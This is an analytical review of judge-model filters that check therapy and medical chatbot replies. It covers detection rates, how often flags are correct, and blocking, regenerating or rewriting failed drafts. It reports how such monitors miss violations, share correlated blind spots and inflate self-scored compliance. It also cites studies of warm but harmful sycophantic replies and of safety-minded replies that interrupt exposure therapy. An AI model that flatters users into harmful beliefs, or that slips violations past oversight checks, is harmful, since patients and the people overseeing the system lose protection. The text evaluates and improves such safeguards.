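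Most of the judges gave higher marks than the experts did, especially for factual accuracy. All nine gave every source of answers the lowest possible toxicity score or close to it. No judge found more than three of the 111 sentences that at least two experts had marked as toxic. The best judges found eight of the 35 sentences in language models' answers that at least two experts had marked as medical advice only a licensed professional should give.

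These numbers probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. The prompt asked for "toxic" text without defining the word, and a judge might do better with a precise rule. The experts often disagreed too. Between them, they marked 453 sentences as toxic, about four times as many as two or more of them agreed on. But the judges that scored 0.50 or less on F1 had a definition and an example, so vague instructions can't fully explain the low scores.

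A caring tone seems to make harmful replies harder for a judge to detect. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies replies that sound empathetic while reinforcing a harmful belief or habit, such as avoidance. In one example, a user who is repeatedly exhausted concludes that they are a useless person. The reply gently suggests that they may be "limited" and should stop putting themselves in situations that "prove it over and over". This reinforces a belief that a therapist would want to examine, even though the reply contains no insults, dangerous instructions or banned words.

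To test whether software could detect such replies, Han and colleagues wrote a harmful, a neutral and a productive reply for each of 500 conversations, matching the three for length and apparent supportiveness. A judge with a rubric scored 0.345 on a version of F1 that averages across categories. A classifier based on word counts scored 0.503, and one given only background data about each exchange scored 0.400. The researchers' own method, which scored 0.649, uses a language model to estimate the user's mood and distorted thinking at each turn, then a separate program to score whether the reply has moved the user in a harmful direction.

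The comparison is probably unfair to the judge, because a word-count classifier is trained on labelled examples and a prompted judge may have been given none. A filter that relied on this judge would still let many such replies through. The structured method's better result fits the approach in the previous section, where the language model outputs facts and code derives the conclusion from them, although 0.649 is still far from reliable.

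### Judging replies during exposure therapy

The draft reply about the party in the first section is one such reply. It warmly tells a patient in exposure therapy that they can skip that week's exercise.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* tested four models on a related treatment, prolonged exposure for post-traumatic stress disorder. Each model replied to 250 moments from artificial therapy sessions, and three judge models scored the replies. In one scene, a patient is describing a car crash from memory and is highly distressed, as the treatment intends. The reference reply is a request for a distress rating, which keeps the patient engaged with the memory. One model instead replied "you are currently safe in this room with me" and suggested a breathing exercise. This interrupts the exposure, much as telling someone to skip the party does, even though it is comforting.

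The judges scored whether a reply acknowledged the patient's distress separately from whether it was therapeutically appropriate, meaning that a therapist following the protocol might have replied that way. At the highest severity, appropriateness fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 for three of the four models. Two of those three still scored 0.89 and 1.00 for acknowledgement, and the third scored 0.61. This level had only six scenes, and the paper's tables give the fourth model 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another. The next level down had 175 scenes, so its results are firmer evidence. Acknowledgement there ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 and appropriateness from 0.48 to 0.90. A judge that mainly rewards acknowledgement would therefore approve many replies that work against the treatment.

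At least one of the three judges may have overlooked the clinical context. The judges almost always agreed about acknowledgement but often disagreed about appropriateness, where Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 0.52 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90. In 396 cases, Opus marked a reply as inappropriate and GPT-5.4 approved it. The researchers read these cases and found that GPT-5.4 had treated the exchange as an ordinary supportive conversation, while Opus had taken the exposure therapy into account. No clinician scored the replies, so the study can't establish how often Opus was right. But both judges had the same scene, rubric and reference reply, which suggests that giving a judge the context doesn't ensure that it will use it.

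A judge with only general safety rules would pass the party draft. A better prompt would include the treatment plan and a specific rule, such as "do not encourage the patient to skip or leave a planned exercise". The rule would also need exceptions, because a patient with a fever should stay at home, and one who can't face the whole evening might reasonably agree with the chatbot to go for twenty minutes.

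Developers could test whether that prompt worked by using the matching method of Han and colleagues. They would write pairs of equally warm replies, one excusing the patient from the party and the other helping them to go, and have clinicians confirm which is which. If the judge can't tell the two replies in a pair apart, it is probably responding to tone.

### Where judges agree with clinicians

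The strongest evidence for judge models comes from work on suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* validates VERA-MH, an automated test of how safely chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. The researchers simulated 90 conversations between language models playing users and three general-purpose chatbots. Three clinicians used a 30-item form to rate each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed possible risk and whether it directed the user to human help. Judge models then filled in the same form.

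With GPT-4o as the judge, chance-corrected agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians themselves. A consensus is easier to match because it smooths out individual quirks, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the judge outperformed the clinicians. When the researchers counted the judge as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76, practically the same as without it. Three other judges agreed with the consensus about equally well, at 0.77 to 0.82.

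By consensus, the clinicians identified a high potential for harm in 106 of 450 ratings. The judges caught 82 to 90 of these, depending on the model, a sensitivity of 77.4% to 84.9%. False alarms were fairly rare. Of the 868 ratings that individual clinicians gave in the two acceptable categories, GPT-4o rated the same item as harmful in 53, which implies a specificity of about 94%.

These results are far better than those on toxic sentences or hidden sycophancy, and the type of violation probably explains much of the difference. Clinicians gave 322 harmful ratings, 144 of them because the chatbot had failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. Many others were for failing to provide crisis resources or encourage the user to seek help. A judge can detect these omissions by looking for a particular question or piece of information. Only one harmful rating was for validating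 the user too much, so the study hardly tested the kind of violation in the party draft.

A filter would also have a harder task than the VERA-MH judges, who rated complete conversations, because it has to decide about one draft before knowing what the user will say next. Agreement appeared higher when users disclosed their risk openly than when they only hinted at it. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, whose staff ran the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

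*TherapyGym* reports that its judge was 99% accurate on four safety flags when compared with expert labels. But accuracy can be high simply because most flags are absent from most conversations, and the paper doesn't report sensitivity. The judge's ratings of therapy skill matched the clinicians' much less closely, with a correlation of 0.56, although two clinicians rating the same sessions reached only 0.58.

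### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a judge as good as those in the VERA-MH study could be wrong most of the time when it raises a flag. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common violations are:

correct share = (violation rate × sensitivity) / (violation rate × sensitivity + (1 − violation rate) × (1 − specificity))

Suppose 5% of drafts break a rule, and the judge has a sensitivity of 85% (the top of the VERA-MH range) and a specificity of 90%. Of 10,000 drafts, 500 break a rule, and the judge catches 425 of them. It also flags 950 of the 9,500 acceptable drafts, so only 425 of its 1,375 flags, or about 31%, are correct.

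The table shows results for the same judge at different violation rates. The violation rate in the top row is close to the rate of harmful ratings in the VERA-MH study.

| Drafts that break a rule | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 2,040 | 360 | 760 | 73% |
| 5% | 425 | 75 | 950 | 31% |
| 1% | 85 | 15 | 990 | 8% |

A test set in which violations are common therefore makes a judge's flags look more trustworthy than they would be in use. When violations are rare, improving specificity raises the share of correct flags far more than improving sensitivity does. At a violation rate of 5%, perfect sensitivity would raise that share only from 31% to 34%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 82%. The specificity of about 94% implied by the VERA-MH results would raise it to 43%.

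If a human reviews the flagged drafts, it may be acceptable that only 31% of them contain real violations. Reading 1,375 flagged drafts to find 425 violations is much more efficient than reading all 10,000, where one draft in 20 contains a violation. But a reviewer who sees about two false alarms for every real violation may start to dismiss flags too quickly, and will never see the 75 violations that the judge missed. The reviewer also has to be available while the patient waits, unless the system holds the reply or sends something else in the meantime.

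With an automatic rewriter, no person dismisses the false alarms, so it would alter 950 acceptable replies to reach 425 bad ones, or about 2.2 good replies for each violation. Even if it fixed every bad reply it reached, it would do more good than harm only if the benefit of fixing a violation was more than 2.2 times the harm of altering a good reply. That is easy to justify when the rewrite only adds a missing crisis number, but harder for a rule about avoidance, where a needless rewrite could turn a sensible suggestion to leave a party early into pressure to stay.

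A second judge could check each flag before the rewriter acts. If it had the same sensitivity and specificity as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would confirm about 361 of the 425 correct flags and only 95 of the 950 false alarms, so 79% of the remaining flags would be correct. The filter would then miss 139 violations instead of 75. If the two judges made the same mistakes, the second would confirm nearly every flag, and the share of correct flags would stay close to 31%.

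## Blocking, amending, regenerating or rewriting a reply that fails

When a checker flags a draft, the software has to send the patient something else. The third step in the argument for filtering is that this replacement is better than the draft. Developers can block the draft and send a stock message, amend the draft by adding or deleting a line, have the model regenerate the reply from the same conversation, or have a model rewrite the draft to remove the fault.

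### What each correction does to the two drafts

The table applies the corrections to the sertraline and party drafts, using invented replies.

| Correction | The patient asking about sertraline sees | The patient dreading the party sees |
|---|---|---|
| Block | "I can't advise on medication. Please contact your doctor or pharmacist." | "I can't help with that. Please speak to your therapist." |
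| Amend | "You can restart sertraline at 100 mg a day. Please check with a professional first." | "It's completely fine to stay home tonight and look after yourself. Your therapist can offer more support." |
| Regenerate | A new answer, with or without a dose | A new answer, perhaps as comforting as the first |
| Rewrite | "Your doctor or pharmacist can tell you what dose to restart on. Tell them about any other medicines you take." | "That sounds exhausting. It's also the exercise you planned for this week. Could you go for twenty minutes?" |

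Blocking works fairly well for the sertraline draft, because a good answer would send the patient to a doctor or pharmacist anyway. It works badly for the party draft, because the patient gets no help with the decision and may well stay at home, which the rule was meant to prevent. A stock message takes almost no time to send, but a patient who rephrases the question will get the same message again. Patients' reactions probably depend on the wording, which developers can easily neglect. The stock messages and referral line that Lyu and colleagues used were placeholders awaiting the clinicians' approval, and the team didn't evaluate them.

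Amending is also fast, and it suits omissions such as a missing crisis number. It helps much less when the draft contains something harmful. Adding a caution after "100 mg a day" leaves the dose on the screen, and adding a line about the therapist leaves in the permission to stay at home. Deleting the harmful sentence would leave the first patient with no answer and the second with only "That sounds exhausting." Patients may also stop reading a referral line if it appears under many replies.

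Regenerating a reply relies on chance, because the model gets the same conversation and instructions and may repeat the fault in different words. The new draft might leave out a dose that the first one included, but a general tendency to comfort people is likely to persist. The system also needs a stock message in case every attempt fails.

Rewriting can fix the fault and keep the rest of the reply, including its tone. But the rewriter needs an accurate description of the fault, because a mistaken criticism can lead it to damage a good reply. Rewriting and regenerating both take time, because the system has to produce new text and should then check it again. Lyu and colleagues reported 14 seconds per exchange. At that rate, checking five drafts would take 70 seconds, a long wait for someone in distress. Developers therefore limit the number of attempts. For example, g-AMIE, a Google research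 system that takes patients' medical histories, allows three.

### A smoking-cessation chatbot that regenerates

In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) tested regeneration with real users. Their chatbot, MIBot, talks to smokers who are unsure about quitting. It uses motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor asks open questions and reflects the answers back, so that clients find their own reasons to change. Counsellors call a client's arguments for changing "change talk" and the arguments for carrying on "sustain talk".

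OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the counsellor. A second copy, the moderator, reads up to five recent exchanges and labels the counsellor's latest message as normal, as encouraging self-harm or as evoking sustain talk. The sustain-talk label covers messages that directly encourage the client to keep smoking, but not neutral reflections of what the client has said. For example, "You're under so much stress that now isn't the time to quit" would work against the treatment, even though it might sound kind. The party draft breaks a similar rule. If the moderator flags a message, the system generates and checks another, up to five attempts.

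Ali and colleagues designed the moderator to be highly sensitive and accepted that it would raise many false alarms. This makes more sense with regeneration than with blocking, because after a false alarm the patient waits a little longer but still gets a full reply. But the moderator's prompt seems to work against high sensitivity, because it limits flags to messages that clearly belong in one of the categories. The paper's description of the moderator gives no measured sensitivity or false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how cautious the moderator was in practice.

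In every experiment, the moderator accepted a reply within four attempts. This shows that the loop ends quickly, but not whether the accepted replies were any better than the rejected ones. Even a moderator that flagged one reply in ten at random would accept one within four attempts 9,999 times out of 10,000. Testing whether the accepted replies were better would require clinicians to compare them with the rejected ones without knowing which were which.

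The participants were 106 people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day. The researchers recruited them online, paid them, and selected them from a group of 159, mainly because they had little confidence that they could quit. On a scale from 0 to 10, average confidence rose from 2.8 before the conversation to 4.5 a week later. About 60% became more confident and 28% did not change. The importance they placed on quitting rose from 5.7 to 6.1, but their readiness to quit did not change significantly. They gave the chatbot an average of 42 out of 50 for empathy; nurses in another study averaged 46. An automated rater, also built on GPT-4o, judged 98% of the chatbot's utterances consistent with motivational interviewing.

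The study can't show that the moderator caused any of these results, because every participant used a chatbot that had one. Participants were chosen for their low confidence, so their scores would tend to rise the next time anyway, and because they were paid, they may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. If the conversations did help, the counsellor's prompt may have been the reason, since the team revised it repeatedly with clinicians. The 98% figure covers only messages that had passed the moderator, so it doesn't show how many of the original drafts would have met the same standard.

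In *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2026) had an older model, GPT-3.5, answer yes or no to whether the advice in each reply was "problematic". They tested candidate prompts for this check on more than 200 examples of inappropriate replies. Thirty-eight students then did CBT exercises with a robot, a chatbot or worksheets for 15 days. Psychological distress fell significantly in the robot and worksheet groups but not in the chatbot group. Both the robot and the chatbot used the check, so this comparison can't isolate its effect either.

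### How many violations survive regeneration

A simple formula gives the share of replies that still break a rule when the system regenerates until the checker accepts. It needs three rates:

- v is the share of drafts that violate a rule.
- s is the checker's sensitivity.
- f is its false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable drafts that it flags.

The checker accepts a violation only if it misses it, which happens for v(1 − s) of all drafts. It also accepts (1 − v)(1 − f) of all drafts correctly. The patient sees only accepted drafts, so the share of these that break a rule is:

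violations among accepted replies = v(1 − s) / [v(1 − s) + (1 − v)(1 − f)]

The example judge from the previous section has 85% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate. If 5% of drafts break a rule, the share among drafts the judge passes falls to 0.0075 / 0.8625, or about 0.9%. If 60% do, as might happen when a patient keeps pressing for a dose, it falls only to 0.09 / 0.45, or 20%. The system would then need more than two attempts on average and would reject all five drafts about 5% of the time.

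Accepting more false alarms to catch more violations can be worthwhile here. With a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, the share of delivered replies that contain violations would fall from 0.9% to about 0.4%, and the system would need an average of 1.5 attempts instead of 1.2.

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. More attempts make it more likely that the patient gets an accepted reply, but don't make an accepted reply more likely to be sound. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this point about computer programs that a model rewrites from scratch until they pass a set of tests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves more generally that as attempts increase, the chance of ending up with a correct answer approaches a ceiling equal to the share of accepted answers that are correct.

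Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong answer does harm but no answer does not. The best number was often five or fewer, and it could be zero if a wrong answer did more harm than a right one did good. This suggests that a health chatbot should fall back on a stock message after very few failures, at least for rules where a violation could cause serious harm.

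### How many violations survive a rewrite

A system that rewrites each flagged draft once needs two more rates:

- r is the share of flagged violations that the rewrite repairs.
- h is the share of wrongly flagged replies that the rewrite spoils, so that they now break a rule.

A violation disappears only if the checker flags it and the rewrite works, so v(1 − s·r) of all replies still contain their original violation. The rewriter also creates new violations in good replies, but only in those that the checker wrongly flagged, which adds (1 − v)·f·h. The total is:

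violations after one rewrite = v(1 − s·r) + (1 − v)·f·h

Suppose that rewriting fixes 90% of flagged violations and introduces a violation into 2% of the good replies flagged by mistake. With the same judge and 5% of drafts in violation, the rate would fall to about 1.4%. Just over half of the remaining violations would be ones the judge missed (0.75% of all replies). Failed repairs would account for another 0.43%, and good replies made worse by rewriting for 0.19%.

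Small violation rates per reply add up over a conversation. If each reply carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one violation in n replies is 1 − (1 − rate)ⁿ. Over 30 replies, the rewrite reduces this chance from about 79% to 34%, so about a third of conversations that long would still contain a violation.

Blocking would do better by this measure. If the stock message never breaks a rule, the only violations left are the missed ones, in 0.75% of replies. But the patient would see about four stock messages in 30 replies, and about three of those would replace an acceptable answer. A study that counts only violations will tend to make blocking look better, even where rewriting would be more useful to patients.

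### Whether models can repair their own replies

The 90% and 2% in this example are assumptions. They don't come from a trial that measured them for clinical rules, but research on self-correction gives some idea of what is realistic.

*Self-Refine* (2023) reported improvements when one model alternately criticised and revised its own answer. Huang and colleagues found the same year that, without outside feedback, models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction worked well where reliable outside feedback was available. The survey found no earlier work showing that models could succeed on general tasks by prompting themselves for feedback.

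More recent results suggest that the main difficulty in revising an answer is finding what is wrong with it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, gave 34 models 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. When asked to improve its answers without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its pass rate from 29.5% to only 31.3% over four revisions. When given the full checklist, it reached 70.7% after one revision. When told which requirements it had failed, it reached 76.4% after one revision and 94.7% after four.

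These results favour a checker that names the broken rule over one that only labels a reply "problematic". They also suggest that a rewriter won't fix faults the checker misses. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half of the checklist, models fixed the faults they were told about but struggled with the others. However, the high pass rates may be somewhat inflated, because the same judge model, GPT-4.1, supplied the feedback and marked the revised answers. As with MIBot's moderator, a reply can satisfy the judge and still be wrong.

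*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using only requirements that ordinary code can check, such as an exact word count or a list of forbidden words. After each draft, the code reported every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest of the 19 models to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A strong current model should therefore almost always manage to delete a dose or insert a crisis number when told to, but a developer who uses a small model to save time or money can't assume it will.

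Depending on the task, 79% to 90% of the failures also included a draft identical to an earlier one. Cases with a repeated draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later. Deleting the earlier drafts from the conversation helped two small models stop repeating drafts, but raised their final success rates by only 5 and 11 percentage points. A filter could stop revising when a draft repeats and send the stock message, which would at least shorten the patient's wait.

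Rewriting can also make good replies worse. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models or model families revise their answers without outside feedback. The gains were large on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to verify. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% correct and spoiled none of its correct answers. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, it got only 35% right at first, then changed about 38% of those correct answers to wrong ones (13.25% of all its answers). Gemini 3 Pro spoiled about 3% of its correct answers on the same questions.

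Spoiling a multiple-choice answer differs from breaking a clinical rule, and a model that receives specific criticism might do less damage. But a high spoilage rate could cancel most of the benefit of rewriting. If the rewriter in the example above spoiled 38% of wrongly flagged replies instead of 2%, 4.8% of replies would break a rule after rewriting, almost as many as the original 5%. Above 40%, rewriting would cause more violations than it fixed. If only 1% of drafts broke a rule, that threshold would fall to about 8%, because a larger share of the rewritten replies would be false alarms.

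Other evidence on self-correction is mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports substantial gains with and without outside information, though the gains were more stable with it. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that performance stabilizes when a model revises repeatedly. A stable reply can still be wrong, so this finding gives little reason to allow many rounds of revision.

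### Why correlated errors make these estimates optimistic

Both formulas assume that the rates of violations, missed flags and failed repairs are the same for every message. In practice, some messages are difficult for the drafting model every time. Iyengar gives an example from mathematics, in which Llama 3 8B solved problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

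The same unevenness weakens regeneration. Suppose drafts break a rule 60% of the time for 5% of patients' messages, and 2.1% of the time for the rest. The average violation rate is still 5%, but the rate after regeneration is 1.3% instead of 0.9%. Three-quarters of the remaining violations come from the few difficult messages, where a good answer probably matters most.

Checkers also miss errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judge models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Using a different type of checker may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models' errors are also correlated with those of models built specifically to make decisions.

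A blind spot in the checker can make regeneration useless. Suppose the chatbot encourages the socially anxious patient to stay at home in 60% of drafts. The checker has no information about the exposure therapy, so it never flags this, but it wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable drafts. The system then discards only acceptable replies, which raises the violation rate from 60% to 62.5%. Regeneration reduces violations only if the checker flags a larger share of the violating replies than of the acceptable ones.

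The rewriting estimate is also optimistic because developers often measure sensitivity on violations written for a test, and the checker may catch fewer of the violations that the chatbot actually produces. If the same model writes, checks and rewrites the reply, it may miss its own mistakes or repeat them in the new version. If the checker caught only 50% of the chatbot's real violations and the rewriter repaired 70% of those, the violation rate after rewriting would be 3.4% instead of 1.4%, and the chance of at least one violation in 30 replies would be 65% instead of 34%.

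Clustering affects the 30-reply estimate differently. If the remaining violations fall mostly on a few patients, fewer conversations will contain one, but those patients will face a much higher risk. For example, an average rate of 1.4% per reply could mean 10% for one patient in ten and about 0.4% for everyone else. Only about 20% of all 30-reply conversations would then contain a violation, but 96% of those with the higher-risk patients would.

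## What happens when the filter is switched on and off

The formulas in the previous section depend on rates that researchers have mostly had to assume. Researchers can test filtering more directly by running the same chatbot with the filter on and off and comparing the replies. The few teams that have done this for health conversations report better replies with the filter on, and some of the improvements are very large. But each team tested its own system, no patients took part, and several of the tests judged replies by criteria that the filter enforces.

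### A chatbot that teaches people about schizophrenia

Waaler and colleagues ran the simplest on/off test. Their chatbot uses GPT-4 to explain a 12,000-word manual that a patient advocacy group wrote for people with schizophrenia and their caregivers. The chatbot may make claims that go beyond the manual only if they are uncontroversial and relevant to managing schizophrenia. It must also tell users that the manual doesn't support these claims and encourage them to check with a suitable authority.

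Their critical analysis filter enforces these rules in four steps:

1. Three judges running on GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, each examine one aspect of the draft. One compares it with the manual passage it cites, one looks for unsupported claims, and one checks its tone and whether the chatbot has slipped into another role, such as therapist.
2. If any of them issues a warning or a rejection, a second set of judges running on GPT-4 reviews the draft and gives reasons.
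3. If a GPT-4 judge rejects the draft, another GPT-4 model edits it to fix the stated problem.
4. The chatbot receives the criticism as a message in the conversation, which may discourage it from repeating the fault.

The team gave each judge a narrow task because the judges' verdicts then matched human verdicts much better. Starting with a cheap model, GPT-3.5, saves money because most drafts follow the rules. But it also limits the filter's sensitivity, because GPT-4 never checks a draft that all three GPT-3.5 judges accept, even if that draft breaks a rule.

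With the filter off, the researchers talked to the chatbot until it began to drift into a role outside its remit. They did this three times, for advice on social interaction, social activism and diet. Another GPT-4 model then took over as the user and asked four questions meant to draw the chatbot further into the role. The researchers ran three conversations from each starting point with the filter on and three with it off, giving nine conversations and 36 replies per condition. The chatbot's prompt contained its rules in both conditions, so the test measured what the filter added to written instructions.

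Three raters from the university's computer science department scored every reply from 0 to 4, and the median counted. A reply earned 4 points if the manual supported it. An unsupported reply earned two points if it stated that it lacked support and two if it encouraged the user to verify it. If it didn't do both, it could earn one point for trying to return to a permitted topic.

The table shows how many replies scored at least 3.

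| Reply | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Second | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Third | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Fourth | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All | 29 of 36 (81%) | 3 of 36 (8%) |

Most of the gap appeared at the first reply, before the conversation could contain warnings about earlier replies. Editing the drafts therefore probably explains much of the improvement, although the warnings may have helped later. Waaler and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of the warnings separately.

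The filter still let some violations through. Only four of the nine filtered conversations had four acceptable replies, and two of the nine ended on a reply that scored 0. None of the unfiltered conversations had four acceptable replies.

### Two errors in the abstract

The paper's abstract gives the result with the filter on as "81% (7/36)", a misprint for 29/36. It also defines an acceptable score as 2 or more, but the counts of 29 with the filter on and 3 with it off are correct only for a threshold of 3. With a threshold of 2, they would be 30 (83%) and 8 (22%). The lower threshold mainly raises the unfiltered chatbot's count, because five of its replies about diet scored exactly 2, presumably for including one of the two disclaimers. Both errors remain in the current version of the paper. The notice *Correction* (Waaler, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) changed only an affiliation and contact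 details.

The improvement is large at either threshold (72 or 61 percentage points), but it may not show that the filter makes replies safer.

### How far to trust the result

A chatbot that drifts in one reply tends to drift in the next, so the 36 replies in each condition are not independent, and comparing whole conversations is fairer. Every filtered conversation contained at least two acceptable replies, and no unfiltered conversation contained more than two. If the filter had made no difference, the three filtered conversations from each starting point could equally have been any three of the six. There are 8,000 ways to choose them, and only the actual choice produces a gap as large as the one observed, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

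But the test used only three starting points, and the team had tuned the judges' prompts on scenarios that included similar ones. Waaler and colleagues acknowledge that the filter might do worse elsewhere, and that the same person wrote the chatbot's prompts and designed the test. They also found it much easier to keep the chatbot within its sources on medication than on social stigma, which is also the difference between the sertraline draft and the party draft.

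The raters did not see one another's scores, but the paper doesn't say whether they knew which replies came from the filtered chatbot. One scoring sheet carries the initials of Waaler, who developed the chatbot, so he was probably a rater. The raters agreed closely, with an average weighted kappa of 0.92, but shared expectations can also produce such agreement.

The most serious weakness is that the score gives points for disclaimers, which the filter can add. The paper's example of an edit is to append "You should verify this information with your therapist", which earns two points regardless of what comes before it. The chatbot's rules require unsupported claims to be uncontroversial, relevant, openly identified as unsupported and accompanied by advice to verify them, but the score depends only on the last two requirements. The draft telling an anxious patient to skip the party and the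 draft giving a dose of sertraline would each score 4 if they ended with both disclaimers.

A single line of code that added both disclaimers to every reply would probably score close to 36 out of 36 on this measure and beat the filter. It would be a useful control for a future test, because any advantage the filter had over it would have to come from something other than disclaimers. Telling readers that a claim lacks support helps them, but it doesn't keep a chatbot within its role.

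The test for false alarms was very small. The researchers had the chatbot answer ten questions that someone newly diagnosed might ask. The filter flagged two of the answers, and most raters agreed with the criticism each time. It didn't flag the other eight. But a filter that wrongly flagged 30% of acceptable replies would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the eight (0.7⁸), so the test can't rule out a fairly high false-alarm rate. False alarms hardly mattered in the adversarial test, because 33 of the 36 unfiltered replies were unacceptable and almost any intervention was likely to help. They would matter more in ordinary use, where far more replies would be acceptable and the filter could make them worse.

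### Fifty-eight rules and a model of the patient

*RAVR-S* (Pelekhov, 2026) tests a more structured filter for therapy conversations. In the basic version, RAVR, a verifier checks each draft against 58 predicates, conditions that a reply either meets or doesn't. It records which rules the draft satisfies and which it violates, and a repair step then tries to fix the violations. The repair step therefore gets the kind of specific feedback that helped models most in the studies of self-correction.

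RAVR-S also estimates the patient's state. At each turn, a separate language model call rates the patient's trust, distress and fatigue from 0 to 3. The system scores three candidate replies using the changes it predicts in that state, picks the best one and repairs it if necessary. This could help with rules that depend on the patient. For example, a reply that presses someone to attend a party might suit a nervous but willing patient but drive away one who is exhausted and has begun to distrust the chatbot.

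Repairing single replies raised adherence to the rules by 16.7 percentage points across 1,500 turns, and one round of repair was enough. Pelekhov also tested RAVR-S on TherapyBench, a new benchmark of 288 multi-turn conversations covering four types of therapy. RAVR-S complied with policy 100% of the time over eight-turn sessions.

Human judges gave a more mixed verdict. In the first of two studies, ten annotators made 1,440 judgements comparing four methods:

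| Method | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Self-Refine (the model criticises and revises its own reply freely) | 73.5% |
| RAVR | 60.7% |
| Generating the reply three times | 34.3% |
| No correction | 31.3% |

RAVR did much better than no correction. Generating three replies barely helped, which suggests that RAVR's advantage came from checking and repairing drafts, not just from having more attempts. But the annotators' favorite was Self-Refine, which has no list of clinical rules. The repairs may have made RAVR's replies stiffer, or the 58 rules may leave out things readers value.

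The annotators could also have preferred replies that were worse as therapy. In the automated tests, Self-Refine adapted its approach to the patient's state in 16.7% of cases, compared with 50% for the uncorrected model. It also scored about nine times as high as RAVR-S on "iatrogenic pressure", a measure of the risk that the chatbot's own behaviour harms the patient. If those scores are accurate, Self-Refine produces replies that annotators like but that can serve patients badly. This would resemble the findings on hidden sycophancy, where warmth made a harmful reply harder to spot.

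In the second study, 20 annotators with advanced degrees in psychology compared RAVR-S with the two strongest alternatives on three-turn dialogues in which the patient's state mattered. RAVR-S won 94.7% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, and the annotators agreed closely with one another. Without the number of ties, it is hard to know what share of all comparisons RAVR-S won. If 40% had been ties, the share would be about 57%.

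The second study also used different annotators, different dialogues and a different version of the system, so any of these could explain why the rule-based method moved from second place to first. The dialogues favoured a system that tracks the patient's state. RAVR-S also chooses among three candidates before repairing one, so its first-place result doesn't show how much the 58 rules contributed. Measuring their contribution would require testing a version with the state estimate but no verifier.

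### Scoring a filter by its own rules

The 100% compliance figure needs particular care because Pelekhov's abstract describes the evaluation as automated but doesn't specify whether the 58 predicates also determined what counted as compliance. If they did, the figure mainly shows that the system kept going until its replies passed its own verifier.

An invented example shows how misleading such a score can be. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's drafts break a rule, and that a useless checker flags 18% of all drafts at random. The system regenerates each flagged draft until the checker accepts one. Measured by the same checker, compliance rises from 82% to 100%, but 20% of the replies that patients see still break a rule.

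A somewhat better checker, with 50% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, would also flag 18% of these drafts. Its self-scored result would show the same rise from 82% to 100%, so that result can't be used to distinguish the two checkers. By the formula in the previous section, the better checker would reduce the true violation rate from 20% to about 12%.

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers single medical questions. Two small Llama models grade each draft from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and the other for the risk of false or unsupported claims. The system releases a reply only if both grades are 2 or lower. Otherwise it revises the draft up to three times and blocks the reply if it still fails. On three benchmarks, 98.7% to 99.8% of replies were "deployable", compared with 60% to 86.7% for GPT-4o mini on its own. But "deployable" means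 that both grades were 2 or lower, which is also the system's rule for releasing a reply.

Nasarian and colleagues tested the evaluator that checks for false claims on MedHallu, a benchmark that pairs true medical answers with invented ones. Given one answer of each kind, the evaluator would assign the higher risk to the invented one about 77% of the time. That is useful but far from reliable, yet the full system scored 99.5% on the same benchmark. The 99.5% therefore can't be read as the share of replies that are safe and true.

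The overlap can also be partial. In *PAIR-SAFE*, Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) built a judge around the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), a clinical scale for rating how well a counsellor practises motivational interviewing. The judge either allows each draft from GPT-4o mini or returns it with feedback. The researchers ran counselling sessions with and without the judge, using a simulated client modelled on transcripts of real sessions.

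With the judge on, the ratio of reflections to questions rose by 0.94 standard deviations on the same MITI scale, attempts to seek the client's collaboration rose by 0.81, and the broader rating of the counselling relationship rose by 0.47. The largest gains were in specific behaviours that the judge's feedback could target directly. A chatbot can raise its ratio of reflections to questions by asking fewer questions, even when the client needs them.

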